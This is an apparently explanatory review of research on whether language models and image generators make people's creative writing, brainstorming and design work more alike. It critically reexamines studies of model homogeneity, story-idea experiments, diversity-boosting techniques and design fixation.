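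In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) found that temperature was weakly correlated with novelty and moderately correlated with incoherence. Raising the temperature can still add variety. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, researchers had GPT-4o write pairs of questions about the same medical abstract, and average similarity fell from 0.91 at temperature 1 to 0.70 at temperature 2.

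Wenger and Kenett also tried raising the temperature when they compared 22 models with 102 people in *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (PNAS Nexus, 2026). Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, reports that the models' answers became more varied but soon turned into gibberish. People who use the newest models often can't change the temperature. According to spintax.site's *Why AI product descriptions all sound the same* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any temperature other than the default, and OpenAI lists the setting as unsupported for GPT-6 Astra.

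### How alike different models are

*Artificial Hivemind* is the best-known evidence that a population using many models may still produce similar work, because different models can give similar answers. In its main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. The researchers described two clusters, one in which time is a river and another in which it is a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute both the description and the baseline. They analysed answers from 43 of the models in the original project and found that 90% of the answers mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. The answers were heavily concentrated on a single image, with many rare alternatives.

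The baseline matters more for judging how alike the models are. The original researchers compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which had a typical similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues used a baseline of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the original study's main threshold for convergence. In the original study, 61% of same-question pairs exceeded that threshold under one sampling method. The models' answers still converge, but much of the apparent gap from the original baseline arises because they address the same question.

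*Artificial Hivemind* also had no human answers for comparison. People have called time a river since antiquity, so human answers might have repeated that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Wenger and Kenett's preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), did compare models with people. Participants listed creative uses for objects such as a fork, wrote chains of associated words, and named ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. The researchers removed 12 suspected bots from their sample and checked the remaining people's results against tests that others had run in person before language models became common. For the main comparison, they used one model from each of seven developers to avoid counting near-copies. The preprint reports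 distances, which are converted to similarities below (1 minus the distance).

| Average cosine similarity | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Word chains | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Unrelated words | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The models' answers were more alike than people's on all three tasks, although their individual originality scores were close to people's, a little higher on two tasks and lower on the word chains. Differences in sentence form can't fully explain the gap in similarity, because it remained when the researchers compared only one-word uses (0.29 for models and 0.15 for people). In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4-turbo included "ocean" in over 90% of its lists on the unrelated-words task.

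Wenger and Kenett's tasks are short and their models date from 2024 or earlier, but later studies of fiction had similar results. Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten models with stories people had posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts. The models' stories were more alike than the human ones, according to both human judges and software, and the most advanced models tended towards a generic average story. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, had already found that plot elements recurred across stories from GPT-4 and LLaMA-3.

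Hu, Underwood and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* that different models' outputs are similar in meaning but differ in form, which a single embedding score doesn't show. A user who switches assistants may therefore notice the new style but not that the ideas are much the same.

### Whether newer training has helped

Newer training methods have not clearly solved the problem. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of small open models, through each stage of its training. They gave 15 kinds of task to the base model and the versions trained from it, and measured how much 16 answers to the same request differed in meaning. The version for step-by-step reasoning kept 38% of the base model's variety, and the version for ordinary instructions kept 34%.

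How much variety each training stage removed depended on the training data. For the reasoning version, instruction tuning on answers from only two other models removed 62% of the variety, and preference training removed another 4 points. The ordinary version, which was trained on a broader mix of sources, lost 38% during instruction tuning and another 23 points during preference training. This complicates Fortier and colleagues' conclusion, since broader examples seem to preserve some variety even if they can't easily change which answers a model gives most often.

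A third version skipped both stages and learned only from automatic rewards, for example for correct mathematics or code. It kept 93% of the base model's variety on average and nearly all of it in creative writing. But an AI judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% of the time for the conventionally trained models' stories.

Some researchers now train models by rewarding quality and variety together. The journalist 刘 (2026) describes one such method from 2025, DARLING, in *AI与人*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily. Commercial systems may also be improving, at least on factual questions. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) describes an analysis of 27 systems whose answers drew on a wider range of claims than three years earlier, though even the most varied system trailed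 a web search by nearly 19%.

Changing the prompt takes less work than retraining the model. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other wordings, such as telling the model to be a poet known for startling images, and all of them made the answers more varied on most embedding measures. With the strongest wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of classifiable answers to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas didn't change significantly, however. In *IDEAFix* (2026), creativity prompts made individual ideas more novel, but models from different providers still produced a shared range of mostly digital and technological solutions.

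Wenger and Kenett got a similar partial gain when they told models to be as bold as possible and promised them $200 for the highest score. Similarity between models on the object task fell from 0.54 to 0.42, still well above the 0.26 between people. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also lowered it, to 0.51.

### From model output to human work

Similar answers from models don't by themselves show that people who use the models will produce similar work. Writers choose among suggestions, rewrite them and ignore many. A continuation also depends on the draft, so people who begin differently may get different suggestions. Someone who recognises a suggestion as a cliché may deliberately write something else.

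In the essay experiment, the suggestions within a menu were about 80% more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3, but the finished essays were only about 6% more alike. The first figure measures similarity among alternatives offered to the same writer, while the second measures similarity among essays by different writers. Still, nobody could have predicted the second from the first. Better evidence comes from experiments that vary the suggestions and then measure the human work, including later ones that deliberately diversify the AI's ideas.

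Padmakumar and He found that the text people wrote themselves stayed varied, but their writers spent about 15 minutes on each essay and completed at most six with AI help. The study was too short to show whether people who write with the same model for months start to repeat its phrases and arguments in their own text.

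## Story ideas and brainstorming, 2024–2026

In the essay experiment, writers could insert the model's sentences into their work. Doshi and Hauser gave writers only a story outline and blocked copying and pasting. Their experiment therefore tests whether a shared source of ideas makes stories more alike even when people write the sentences themselves.

### Eight-sentence stories

The 293 writers came from an online research panel in the United Kingdom and weren't selected for skill. Each wrote an eight-sentence story for readers aged about 15 to 24. Software randomly assigned each writer a setting (the open seas, a jungle or another planet) and a group with no AI, one AI idea on request, or up to five. Clicking a button asked GPT-4 for a three-sentence summary of an adventure story in that setting. Writers couldn't reword the request or reply to the answer. Those allowed up to five ideas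 asked for 2.55 on average, and about a quarter asked for all five.

Another 600 people then rated the stories on nine-point scales, before learning which writers had been offered AI ideas. Each story received about 12 evaluations. "Usefulness" here means that a story suits its audience and could become a published book, which is closer to commercial promise than practical use.

| Average | No AI | One idea | Up to five ideas |
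|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 95 | 100 | 98 |
| Novelty (1–9) | 3.85 | 4.06 (+5.4%) | 4.16 (+8.1%) |
| Usefulness (1–9) | 5.02 | 5.21 (+3.7%) | 5.48 (+9.0%) |
| Similarity to the rest of the group (0–100) | 89.96 | 90.83 | 90.68 |

Evaluators also found the stories from the five-idea group better written, more enjoyable and more likely to have a surprising twist, but no funnier. The gains are modest, and a story's group explains less than 1% of the variation in individual ratings, because readers disagree and stories differ for many other reasons.

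The published margins of error are probably too narrow, because the analysis accounted for each evaluator rating several stories but not for about a dozen people rating each story. If one writer in the AI group had a brilliant premise, all of that story's ratings would reflect it. This matters most for the gain in novelty from a single idea, which was already the weaker result (p = 0.021). When the researchers adjusted for the evaluator, the order of the stories and the setting, that gain shrank from 0.21 to 0.13 points and was no longer statistically significant.

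### Who gained

Before writing, participants took the unrelated-words test that Wenger and Kenett later gave to language models. Psychologists use the test as a quick measure of *divergent thinking*, the ability to come up with many different ideas.

Writers who scored low on the word test gained the most from AI ideas, while those who scored high gained little or nothing. With up to five ideas, the novelty of low scorers' stories rose by 10.7% and the usefulness by 11.5%, and evaluators rated the stories up to 26.6% better written. Ten extra points on the word test were associated with about 0.38 extra points of novelty in the group without AI, but only about 0.10 in the five-idea group. A single idea hardly changed this relationship, so low scorers caught up on novelty only when they could see several ideas.

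The most novel story written without AI averaged 6.11 out of 9 and the most novel in the one-idea group 6.19, so high scorers still had room to improve on the scale. Doshi and Hauser found no sign that AI ideas lifted the best work beyond what creative people manage alone. A likely explanation is that the AI supplied a competent premise, which helps most when the writer's own would have been weak. This levelling concerns only ratings, so it isn't evidence that the stories became more alike.

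### What the 10.7% and 8.9% measure

The paper's most quoted figures on similarity are 10.7% for one idea and 8.9% for up to five. They express the increase in the average similarity score as a percentage of the range of scores among stories written without AI, which was 8.10 points, not as a percentage of the average itself. Access to one idea raised the average by 0.871 points, or 10.7% of that range, and access to up to five raised it by 0.718 points, or 8.9%. The 10.7% gain in novelty among low scorers is a separate result.

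The increases are 0.97% and 0.80% of the starting score of 89.96. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, misread the figures and describe the similarity scores themselves as rising by 10.7% and 8.9%, which overstates the rise roughly elevenfold.

Neither percentage is very informative. The range depends entirely on the two most extreme stories and tends to widen as a study grows, so the same effect would be a smaller percentage in a larger sample. The increase of less than 1% understates the effect, because scores of this kind cluster near the top of the scale, where a one-point difference matters more than it seems to. It is more useful to compare the increases with the usual spread of the unaided stories' scores. The published standard error implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the increases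 are roughly half a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average story in the one-idea group was closer to its group's centre than about 70% of the unaided stories were to theirs. That is a moderate effect, though the calculation mixes all three settings and doesn't correct for length.

Anchoring on the AI's ideas seems to have made the stories more alike. Stories by the 175 writers who asked for an idea had an average similarity of 87.6 to the first idea the writer saw. Unaided stories, and those by the 23 people who could have asked for an idea but didn't, both had an average similarity of 82.9 to a randomly chosen AI idea about the same setting. People who turn down help may differ from those who accept it, but the results are what we would expect if stories moved towards the ideas their writers had read.

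### Is it a social dilemma?

Doshi and Hauser compare their results to a *social dilemma*, in which each person does better by choosing one option whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if they all choose it. Overfishing is a standard example. Writers who discover that AI ideas earn them better ratings have a reason to use AI more, but the more writers do so, the narrower the range of stories becomes. Doshi and Hauser warn of a "downward spiral" if publishers embrace stories that use AI ideas.

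Whether this follows from the data depends on a quantity that the experiment didn't measure. Suppose AI ideas add g points to the rating of a writer's own story, and that sameness costs every writer up to c points, in proportion to the share s of other writers who use AI:

result with AI = g − c × s

result without AI = −c × s

Each person always does better by g if they use AI. Everyone gets 0 if nobody uses it and g − c if everyone does, so there is a dilemma only if c is larger than g. In the experiment, g was about 0.31 points of novelty for access to five ideas. The experiment provides no estimate of c, because all the evaluators read a similar mixture of stories and nobody asked them what they would lose if the stories were more alike. Based on the ratings alone, it is better for everyone to have AI ideas.

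The loss might instead fall only on writers who use AI, if readers tire of AI-inspired stories but still welcome the others. Those writers would lose c × s, so writers would have a reason to take up AI only until s reached g ÷ c. With c at 0.62, for example, adoption would stop at about half. By then AI would no longer give its users an advantage, but no writer would be worse off than before AI arrived, and there would be no spiral. Readers might still have a narrower choice of stories.

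The incentive to use AI is also weaker than the social dilemma argument requires. Writers with AI ideas didn't rate their own stories any higher, so they may never notice the gain, and high scorers on the word test gained almost nothing. Disclosure could reduce the benefit further. After the evaluators learned who had been offered AI, they gave writers in the one-idea group 25% less credit for ownership of their stories, and those in the five-idea group 31% less. Five ideas also produced more useful stories than one did, with no larger rise in similarity, so the trade-off between quality and variety wasn't fixed even within this experiment. The experiment is good evidence that individual ratings and similarity rose together, but the social dilemma is a plausible conjecture about what would happen next.

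### More ideas each, more overlap between people

Each writer in that study produced one story, so the results can't show whether AI narrows the range of ideas a person comes up with. Anderson and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT with a deck of cards could test this, because participants brainstormed long lists. They recruited 36 people and dropped three who hadn't followed the instructions. Each person spent eight minutes on each of four problems, two with ChatGPT (version 3.5) and two with the cards. One problem was how to make a stuffed toy more fun to play with, and another was what would happen if gravity suddenly became very weak. The researchers asked for as many ideas as possible, and for ideas that no one else would think of.

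With ChatGPT, people listed 8.4 ideas per problem, compared with 7.3 with the cards, and their ideas covered 27% more categories. Their ideas were also closer to the average of everyone's ideas, at an average distance of 0.24 with ChatGPT and 0.28 with the cards (p = 0.038). Despite the longer lists, people had slightly fewer ideas that nobody else had thought of (0.74 compared with 0.97), though this difference could easily be chance. The extra ideas seem to have been mostly ones that other people had too.

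The study measured what people handed in, but it had only 33 participants, which is few for such a small difference. The 95% interval for the difference in distance starts at almost zero, and the researchers tested many other outcomes. On its own, the result would be weak support for homogenisation. It is more convincing because the same effect had already appeared in Doshi and Hauser's study and the essay experiment, which used other tasks.

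How people used ChatGPT during the sessions helps explain the overlap. Almost two thirds began by writing down their own ideas, and only one copied a whole ChatGPT answer unedited. But 31 of the 36 people recruited pasted the wording of the problem straight into the chat, so ChatGPT repeatedly received nearly the same request. Those who tried more inventive requests, such as asking for answers from an athlete's point of view, didn't produce noticeably more unusual ideas, although the study may have been too small to detect a benefit.

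Anderson and colleagues also point to how much work a prompt leaves to the user. Users have to interpret a card that reads "Turn it upside down" before they have an idea for a toy, and different people interpret it differently. ChatGPT's answers look finished, so users can adopt them with little thought. One participant said that ChatGPT "allowed me to turn my brain off." If they are right, an assistant could reduce homogenisation by giving vaguer answers, though few users would welcome that. Their other proposals included adding random material to the requests sent to the model and warning users when an answer is a cliché. Later studies tried versions of both.

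### A human partner instead

In *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, Clin Lai, Roger Beaty and two colleagues randomly assigned people to work with another person (68 pairs) or with GPT-4o (72 pairs). Partners took turns going first as they thought of unusual uses for objects and wrote short stories. In *Q&A*, an interview for Penn State University (McAuliffe, 2026), Lai said that a human partner is a closer comparison to AI than working alone, because AI also contributes language to the work.

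The pairs with GPT-4o appeared more creative at first, but the researchers attribute this mainly to the length of the AI's contributions. People's own responses were less creative when their partner was an AI than when it was a person, and the pairs with GPT-4o were no more original or diverse than the human pairs. Beaty went further in the interview, saying that the human pairs "produced more diverse ideas" and that their advantage grew as they went on. That remark could refer to variety within one pair's list or across pairs.

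The experiment measured people's own work as well as the joint result, and its groups of about 70 pairs each were large enough to detect moderate differences. But no one worked alone, so we can't tell whether people did worse with GPT-4o because the AI dulled their thinking or because they missed the boost that a human partner gives. If the AI dulls thinking, a writer who would otherwise work alone should avoid it, but if human partners simply help more, that writer might still do better with an AI partner than with none.

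### Ideas from ten personas

If stories become more alike because people get similar ideas, giving them different ideas should prevent this. Wan and Kalman tested this by repeating the story experiment with more varied plots. They first sent GPT-4 the original request, for a story about another planet, 30 times. Pairs of the resulting plots had an average similarity of 91.0 on a scale of 0 to 100.

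They then had a language model invent ten *personas*, fictional authors with different cultures, interests and ways of thinking. One was Carlos, from the Caribbean, who loves comedy and technology. GPT-4o wrote 30 plots as each persona, all about adventures on other planets. The average similarity was 87.4 between plots by the same persona and 82.9 between plots by different personas. Carlos's plots stood out most, with details such as a floating hotel drifting off into space. Those of Elena, an entrepreneurial North American, stood out least, perhaps because models write like her by default.

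These figures describe the AI's output, and they don't isolate the effect of the personas. The researchers also changed the model and asked for a whole list of plots at once, which gave the model a chance to avoid repeating earlier ones. These changes could explain why even plots by a single persona were more varied than those from the original request. The personas can explain the further drop, from 87.4 for plots by the same persona to 82.9 for plots by different ones.

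In the human part of the study, 100 people each wrote an eight-sentence story. One group received no plots, another could request one, and the third could request up to five, all drawn at random from the pool of 300. The researchers excluded three people in the group without plots who admitted using other AI, which left 97 stories, with 32 or 33 per group.

| Change in similarity compared with no AI (points) | One idea | Up to five ideas |
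|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, one fixed request | +0.87 | +0.72 |
| Persona plots, same measure | −0.49 (p = 0.30) | −0.36 (p = 0.46) |
| Persona plots, pairs of stories | −1.07 (p = 0.02) | −0.49 (p = 0.29) |

On the original measure, persona plots made no significant difference to how alike the stories were. Wan and Kalman also compared the stories in pairs, using a model that allows for each story appearing in many pairs, and found that stories from the one-plot group were significantly more varied than the unaided ones. In a Bayesian analysis, the one-plot group's similarity was an estimated 0.88 points lower, with a 95% probability that the difference was between 0.04 and 1.69 points. The researchers also cite the richer descriptive and emotional vocabulary of the AI-assisted stories (p = 0.017 and p = 0.011), but that doesn't show that different people's stories were less alike.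 The evidence that persona plots increase diversity is still weak. When the researchers gave each story a single average score, they found no significant difference among the three groups (p = 0.10).

The sample is too small to establish that persona plots leave diversity unchanged. The researchers estimate that they had a 55% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, and that they would have needed about 165 people for the usual 80%. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a rise as large as the one in the original study. The two studies differ by about 1.4 points for the one-idea groups, with a margin of error of about one point, according to a rough calculation from the published figures.

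But that gap comes from comparing two experiments with different people, models and dates. No one in the persona study received ideas from the original request, so the most important comparison wasn't randomized. A proper test would randomly assign some writers to varied plots and others to uniform ones. No one rated the stories for creativity, either. Plots that keep stories diverse may be odder and less helpful, in which case writers would lose the gains that made AI ideas attractive.

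### One general assistant or two specialists

In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) tested the use of different AI models within one person's writing session. Participants wrote an argumentative essay and a creative one, with five minutes for each. Some had no AI, some had one general assistant (either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2), and some had both models at once in different roles. For creative essays, one model focused on imagination and voice and the other on craft and structure. For argumentative essays, one raised objections and the other checked logic and evidence. The assistants commented on the draft in messages of at most 50 words.

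The researchers extracted key points from the finished essays, much as Padmakumar and He had done, and compared them across different people's essays on the same question. Average similarity was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was statistically significant (p = 0.033), while two assistants made practically no difference (p = 0.95).

The study does not establish that two assistants preserve diversity better than one, because the direct comparison between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). Even the increase with one assistant would not survive the correction for multiple comparisons that the researchers applied to their quality scores. Only 247 of the 419 people recruited produced two usable essays and passed the attention check. That is a reasonable sample for judging quality, but too small for detecting a difference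 of 0.011 between averages.

Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because the number of assistants, their roles and the mix of models all changed together. Writers' use of different models probably doesn't explain why the two-assistant group's essays stayed varied, since everyone in that group had the same pair, while the single-assistant group was divided between Claude and ChatGPT. If the effect is real, the specialised roles may be responsible, or writers may have felt freer to disagree when they saw two opinions.

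Help from one assistant improved essay quality by 0.33 points on a five-point scale, and help from two improved it by 0.23. GPT-5.2 scored the essays and was also one of the assistants. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human raters on a subset of 83 essays, but it may still have favoured essays that followed its own advice. More people felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants than with one. One participant found it distracting when suggestions appeared from ChatGPT and then from Claude.

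A larger study suggests that the effect of an assistant on the diversity of people's ideas depends on how it helps. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Feuerriegel, 2025) describes an experiment with 486 people in which a model either rewrote their ideas or used suggestions or questions to prompt them to elaborate. Rewriting improved quality substantially but made the ideas less diverse and reduced people's sense of owning them. Suggestions and questions also improved quality, but without reducing diversity or ownership. A second experiment with 640 people in a different setting confirmed the findings. These results conflict somewhat with the essay study, where the single assistant only gave comments and still seems to have made people's points more alike. The samples here are much larger, so this is the stronger evidence that AI help can improve ideas without making them more alike.

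### Steering away from the common answer

Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, addressed the problem that users can't tell which answers are common. Their Semantic Repulsion Technique has a model answer the user's request 12 times. Software then turns the answers into embeddings, averages them and draws a map with a "Yellow Zone" where the answers cluster. The user moves a slider to set how far a new answer should be from that cluster.

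The slider works on the model's choice of words. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a raw score, which software then converts into a probability. The technique runs a larger and a smaller model side by side and combines their scores:

new score = larger model's score − λ × smaller model's score

The slider sets λ, which multiplies the smaller model's score for a word before that score is subtracted from the larger model's. The idea is that a word even a small model can predict is probably an obvious one. In an invented example, the larger model scores "river" 5 and "ledger" 3, while the smaller model scores them 4 and 1. With λ at 0, "river" is likelier. With λ at 1.2, which the researchers call strong, "river" falls to 5 − 4.8 = 0.2 and "ledger" to 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, so "ledger" becomes likelier.

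This subtraction alone produced gibberish, because the smaller model can give a nonsensical word a very low score, and subtracting that score raises the word's ranking. The software therefore excludes any word to which the larger model gives too low a probability. It also lowers the scores of words from phrases that appeared repeatedly in the 12 sample answers.

Khan and Wester report that the technique "increases semantic diversity by 85-167%", depending on the type of task. That range refers to the increase in distance between the new answers and the model's own average answer. In creative writing, this distance rose from 0.27 to 0.50. But answers can all move away from the average in the same direction without becoming more different from one another. The researchers also measured the average distance between answers, which rose in creative writing from 0.40 to 0.49, or by a little over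 a fifth. That is a worthwhile gain for a model's output, but much smaller than the reported range.

The study's 16 participants rated ready-made answers from four versions of the system, including one with strong repulsion and one with ordinary settings, without knowing which version had produced each answer. No part of the study involved people writing with the tool. Participants rated the strong version's answers as more useful than the ordinary version's (3.60 against 3.10 out of 5) and more coherent (3.92 against 3.48). They also rated them higher for originality, the quality the technique is meant to improve (3.40 against 2.85), but the originality differences among the four versions weren't statistically significant (p = 0.062).

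Sixteen people are too few to establish how readers in general would judge the texts, though they are enough to find faults in an interface. Each version supplied only one answer per task, so a single good or bad answer could have swayed the ratings. Because the participants didn't write anything, the study can't show whether people who use the technique would produce more varied work. They might edit an unusual answer back towards something familiar.

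The participants wanted to be different. One asked, "Why would I write a story that 500 other people already did!" But before the researchers explained the map, only four of the 16 understood that its Yellow Zone marked common answers. Six thought it marked the best answers, so they would presumably have aimed for it.

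## Image generators and design work, 2024–2026

Design researchers were studying how examples narrow people's ideas decades before image generators existed. The question is more pressing now that generators such as Midjourney and DALL-E can turn a few words into a finished picture. A designer who asks for a robot sees its face, colours and proportions before drawing anything, whereas a writer who reads a three-sentence plot still has to imagine the characters and setting.

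### How researchers score design fixation

In 1991, Jansson and Smith gave some people a design problem with an example solution and others the problem alone. Both groups produced about as many designs, but those who had seen the example made designs that resembled it more, as Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) recount in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*. People may copy even features that don't suit the task. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) cites research in which people reproduced an example's features despite being encouraged to avoid them.

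When many designers see the same example, fixation can affect the whole pool. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on design contests. Entries were better on average but much less original in contests where entrants could see the leading submissions.

Researchers score fixation by counting the features that a design shares with the example. They also count how many ideas each person has, how many different kinds of idea those are (variety) and how rare each kind is among the participants (originality). Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues used these formulas:

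fixation = features shared with the example ÷ features counted in the example

variety = (kinds of idea the person drew − 1) ÷ (kinds of idea in the whole study − 1)

originality = 1 − (other participants who drew that kind of idea ÷ all other participants)

The example in the study had 14 features, and the participants' sketches fell into 83 kinds. A sketch with seven of the features would score 7 ÷ 14, or 0.5, for fixation. A participant whose sketches covered four kinds would score (4 − 1) ÷ (83 − 1), or 0.04, for variety. If six of the other 59 participants had also drawn a cat, a cat would score 1 − 6 ÷ 59, or 0.90, for originality.

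Variety in this sense describes one person's set of sketches. Originality doesn't directly measure collective diversity either, because it compares people across the whole study. A low score can mean that AI users drew the same things as one another or the same things as the other participants.

### The chatbot avatar experiment

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues asked 60 people to sketch as many ideas as they could in 20 minutes for an avatar for a kind, loving, caring and intelligent chatbot. The participants had some experience of visual design, but few had worked in the industry. All of them received instructions with a picture of a cute robot, labelled as an example for reference only. The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to work unaided, 20 to use Google Images and 20 to use Midjourney, which returned four images for each prompt.

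The averages below come from the published estimates. The percentages are the probability, according to the researchers' statistical model, that a tool did worse than no tool. (The figures for sketches assume that the model counted those after each person's first, which reproduces the study's total of 277.)

| Average | Unaided | Image search | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features shared with the example, out of 14 | 3.3 | 4.6 (98%) | 4.9 (over 99%) |
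| Sketches per person | 5.5 | 3.7 (98%) | 4.6 (76%) |
| Kinds of idea per person | 3.7 | 2.9 (92%) | 3.1 (86%) |
| Originality (0–1) | 0.86 | 0.85 (80%) | 0.83 (97%) |

The evidence is strongest for copying. Sketches by Midjourney users shared about 1.6 more features with the robot than unaided sketches did. The loss of originality was small, equivalent to about ten other people having the same kind of idea instead of eight. There is a 24% chance that Midjourney did not reduce the number of sketches.

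The paper concludes that Midjourney users also had fewer and less varied ideas than people with image search, but in its own estimates, image search reduced both the number and the variety of ideas more than Midjourney did. Midjourney users copied slightly more of the robot's features, but the difference is too small to establish that either tool is worse. The experiment is better evidence against looking for pictures during a short sketching session than against using AI in particular.

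Some of the harm came from lost time, because people weren't drawing while they searched or wrote prompts. Midjourney was also slow to respond in May 2023, when the experiment took place. After the researchers adjusted for time spent sketching, Midjourney no longer appeared to reduce the number of sketches. People might therefore produce more ideas with a faster generator, but speed alone wouldn't stop them copying.

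### From prompt to copied feature

The prompts help explain why 44% of the images made with Midjourney showed humanoid robots similar to the example. Midjourney users wrote 117 prompts, averaging three or four words each. Of these, 44% contained a word from the instructions, such as "kind" or "caring", and 57% contained "robot", "chatbot" or the mistaken "chatbox".

When the latest set of images had more of the example's features, the participant's next sketch tended to have more of them too (a correlation of 0.56 across 82 sketches). This doesn't prove that the images influenced the sketches, because someone with robots in mind would both ask for robots and draw them. But one participant said, "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak it a little bit."

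Some participants moved away from the example but became stuck on the AI's images instead, which the researchers call *fixation displacement*. One person typed "goddess" and then drew three similar women's faces, all close to Midjourney's pictures. These sketches scored low for fixation because they shared few features with the example robot, so the feature count understates how much people copied from the AI. Another participant started with "dragon", moved on to a robot Einstein and finished with an abstract design, which shows that the tool didn't force anyone to settle on an idea early.

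Displacement is also a problem for researchers who let people design with a generator to learn what those people want. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* warns that it becomes hard to tell which parts of a prototype reflect the participant's idea and which come from the system.

### Why a polished image may be harder to escape

A rough sketch leaves decisions open. If it shows a head as a plain circle, the designer still has to choose a face, a material and a colour, and different designers will choose differently. A polished image already includes these details, and keeping them takes less effort than replacing them. Earlier experiments that Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues cite support this account. Detailed, complete examples tended to cause more fixation, while showing only part of a photograph reduced it.

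The researchers suspect that Midjourney's rich images had the same effect, but they didn't compare polished images with rough ones. Google Images also returns mostly finished pictures, which may be why people who used it copied nearly as much.

Professional designers have made a similar complaint. In *Inkspire* (2025), Lin, Kittur and colleagues describe a day with seven designers from a large car company, who found AI images "too complete" to build on. They often felt they could only accept a design or throw it away.

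### Tools meant to prevent fixation

Lin and colleagues responded with Inkspire, a sketching tool that presents AI-generated designs as rough sketches. A designer who wants a "protective" car first gets a list of analogies from a language model, such as a tortoise or an armadillo. After each pen stroke, the software generates a new design, converts it to a faint line drawing, and places the drawing beneath the canvas for the designer to trace or ignore.

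Six professional designers and six novices tried Inkspire and ControlNet, a system that generates images from a sketch and a prompt. Each participant designed a serene lamp with one tool and a fluid chair with the other. On seven-point scales, they rated Inkspire higher for exploration (5.83 against 3.83) and inspiration (5.92 against 4.00). They also gave themselves more credit for the designs they made with Inkspire, though their sense of ownership didn't differ significantly between the tools.

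Each person's prompts were less alike when they used Inkspire, with an average similarity of 0.51 compared with 0.76. This difference is partly by design, because Inkspire supplies the analogies that serve as prompts. Only the participants rated the finished designs. The study concerns exploration within one designer's session, and the researchers warn that different designers' images could still converge if everyone uses the same model. Two people who ask Inkspire for a serene lamp may well get overlapping lists of analogies.

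*Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025) tested HAICo, a system that offers a grid of ideas from distant subjects, such as mythology and internet memes, before it generates a full image. Twenty-four people, mostly computer scientists with no formal design training, made posters with HAICo and with ChatGPT. Five raters who didn't know which system was used for each poster scored the HAICo posters 3.22 out of 5 for novelty and the ChatGPT posters 2.41. Usefulness scores didn't differ significantly. Four of the raters had taken part in the study, but their own posters were a small share of what they rated.

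The posters each person kept were also more varied with HAICo (the average distance between image embeddings was 0.48, compared with 0.36). This is good evidence for greater individual originality and for variety within one person's set. The researchers could have used the same embeddings to compare posters by different people, but they didn't report doing so. Participants disagreed about authorship. Two felt less in control because the system had supplied the main idea, while two others felt more in control because its menus let them specify changes precisely.

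FocusGen, the system in *Focus Gen* (Choi, Zou and colleagues, 2026), uses a simulated audience to vary its images. Each of its 1,000 personas combines details sampled from US census data with a life story written by a language model. The designer chooses some of the personas and writes questions about their tastes, and the software uses each persona's answers to generate and refine a separate image.

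The researchers compared sets of nine images from nine simulated personas with sets of nine from a generic assistant, across five tasks such as logos and bedrooms. The average distance between images was 0.19 with personas and 0.12 without, and 20 people who viewed the sets side by side also tended to find the persona sets more varied. The persona prompts were much longer and differed more in wording, so the simulated tastes may not explain the difference. With real people's answers to an open question about their tastes, the distance was 0.26, so the personas produced less variety than real people's answers did.

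Sixteen creative professionals then worked on a task with their usual AI tool and again with FocusGen. They largely agreed that FocusGen suggested ideas they hadn't thought of (6.1 out of 7), and one was impressed by a coffee festival poster featuring a caffeine molecule. Choi and colleagues don't compare the two sessions, because the order was fixed and the models and number of images differed. Some of the surprising ideas may also reflect stereotypes, since robots appeared among the mascots for a beauty fair only after participants changed the gender of the personas.

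The FocusGen study found that the tool increased the variety of options one designer sees. It didn't measure how varied each designer's finished concepts were, or how much different designers' concepts resembled one another.

De Freitas and colleagues describe a more direct remedy for similarity between designers' work. Contest organisers could show entrants AI-made variants of the leading designs instead of the originals. The variants would keep the composition and motifs but change the visual style, so entrants could learn what makes a design work without all copying the same surface details.

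### Do the generators themselves fixate?

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* that generative models have a form of design fixation too. Ten novice designers used ChatGPT and Midjourney to produce 96 office chair designs, which the researchers compared with 105 entries from the Red Dot design contest. The AI-assisted chairs were about 15% closer together in shape and 17% closer in colour, but only 2% closer in texture and 1% closer overall. Only two of the 96 images showed a chair from the front, and most of the others used a 45-degree angle.

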